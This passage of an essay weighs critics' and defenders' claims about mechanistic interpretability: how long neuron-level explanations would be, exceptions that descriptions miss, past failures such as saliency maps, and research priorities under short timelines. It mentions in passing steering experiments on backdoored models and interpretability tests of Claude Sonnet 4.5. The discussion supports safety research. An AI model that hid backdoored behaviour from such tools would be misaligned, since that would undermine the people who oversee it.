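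Step 2 treats explaining the whole model and answering one question about it as the same task. If each of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had a 20-word description, the full list would have about 9 million words. Reading it would take some 600 hours, and nobody could hold it all in mind. But people use long manuals by looking up the part they need, and AI agents can do the searching. Tigges and colleagues successfully predicted neurons' activity from short descriptions, which makes such a manual more plausible, and Cammarata is optimistic for similar reasons. The critics are still right that the manual would be long. It would also grow with the model, since inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token.

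To support the third step, the article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could detect pedestrians in images, people would have solved the problem long before. However, a short explanation of one decision doesn't imply that a small model could make all such decisions, because an explanation can be short because it refers to things that the model computes elsewhere. For example, "The model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin" explains one answer without containing the thousands of facts that the model would need for other cities.

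The fourth step is the critics' best point. A description can fit every example and still miss an exception, as happened with the line width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also think that networks combine some readable structure with a long tail of messy rules, on which researchers have made little progress. But the top-down approach has the same weakness, because a direction learned from examples can fail on unusual cases, as happened in the steering experiments on backdoors.

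The track record in step 5 includes several failures. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a decision, barely changed when researchers gave some of the network's layers random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset responded to different kinds of sentence on another. But "almost no returns" is no longer a fair description of interpretability as a whole. The article dates from May 2025, before the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and before natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic trace unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data.

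The critics' claim about returns is more accurate for full reverse-engineering. The steering vector used with Sonnet 4.5 is the kind of top-down tool they recommend, so this case supports their conclusion about methods but weakens their claim about returns.

### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

Several of these disputes are factual, and critics and defenders make predictions about them that experiments could refute. Researchers can check whether a tool that passes tests on known behaviours misses planted behaviours of a new kind, and whether explanations of mechanisms hold up better than probes on unfamiliar text. They can also measure how much longer an explanation must be to cover the exceptions. The value of a search that finds no dangerous mechanism is also a factual question.

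Other disagreements are about what to do when the facts are uncertain. Nanda, Engels and colleagues are willing to leave the messy rules unexplained, or to limit the harm they can cause, while defenders of reverse-engineering think a dangerous behaviour could go undetected in those rules. The two sides could agree on how much is unexplained and still disagree on whether to accept it.

The choice between quick results and long research depends on both values and expectations about timelines. Suppose a practical project will certainly deliver 3 units of benefit, and an ambitious one has a 5% chance of delivering 100. The ambitious project looks better because its average benefit is 5 units. But if it needs ten years and dangerous systems arrive in five, it is worth little, however much its supporters value understanding. Google DeepMind's team cites short timelines as one reason for its choice,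 so someone who shares its values but expects more time could choose differently.

Google DeepMind's team and the critics of reverse-engineering are closer in practice than in their arguments. The team wants reverse-engineering to continue as one approach among many, and the critics would reduce its funding without ending it. They disagree about how many researchers should work on it.
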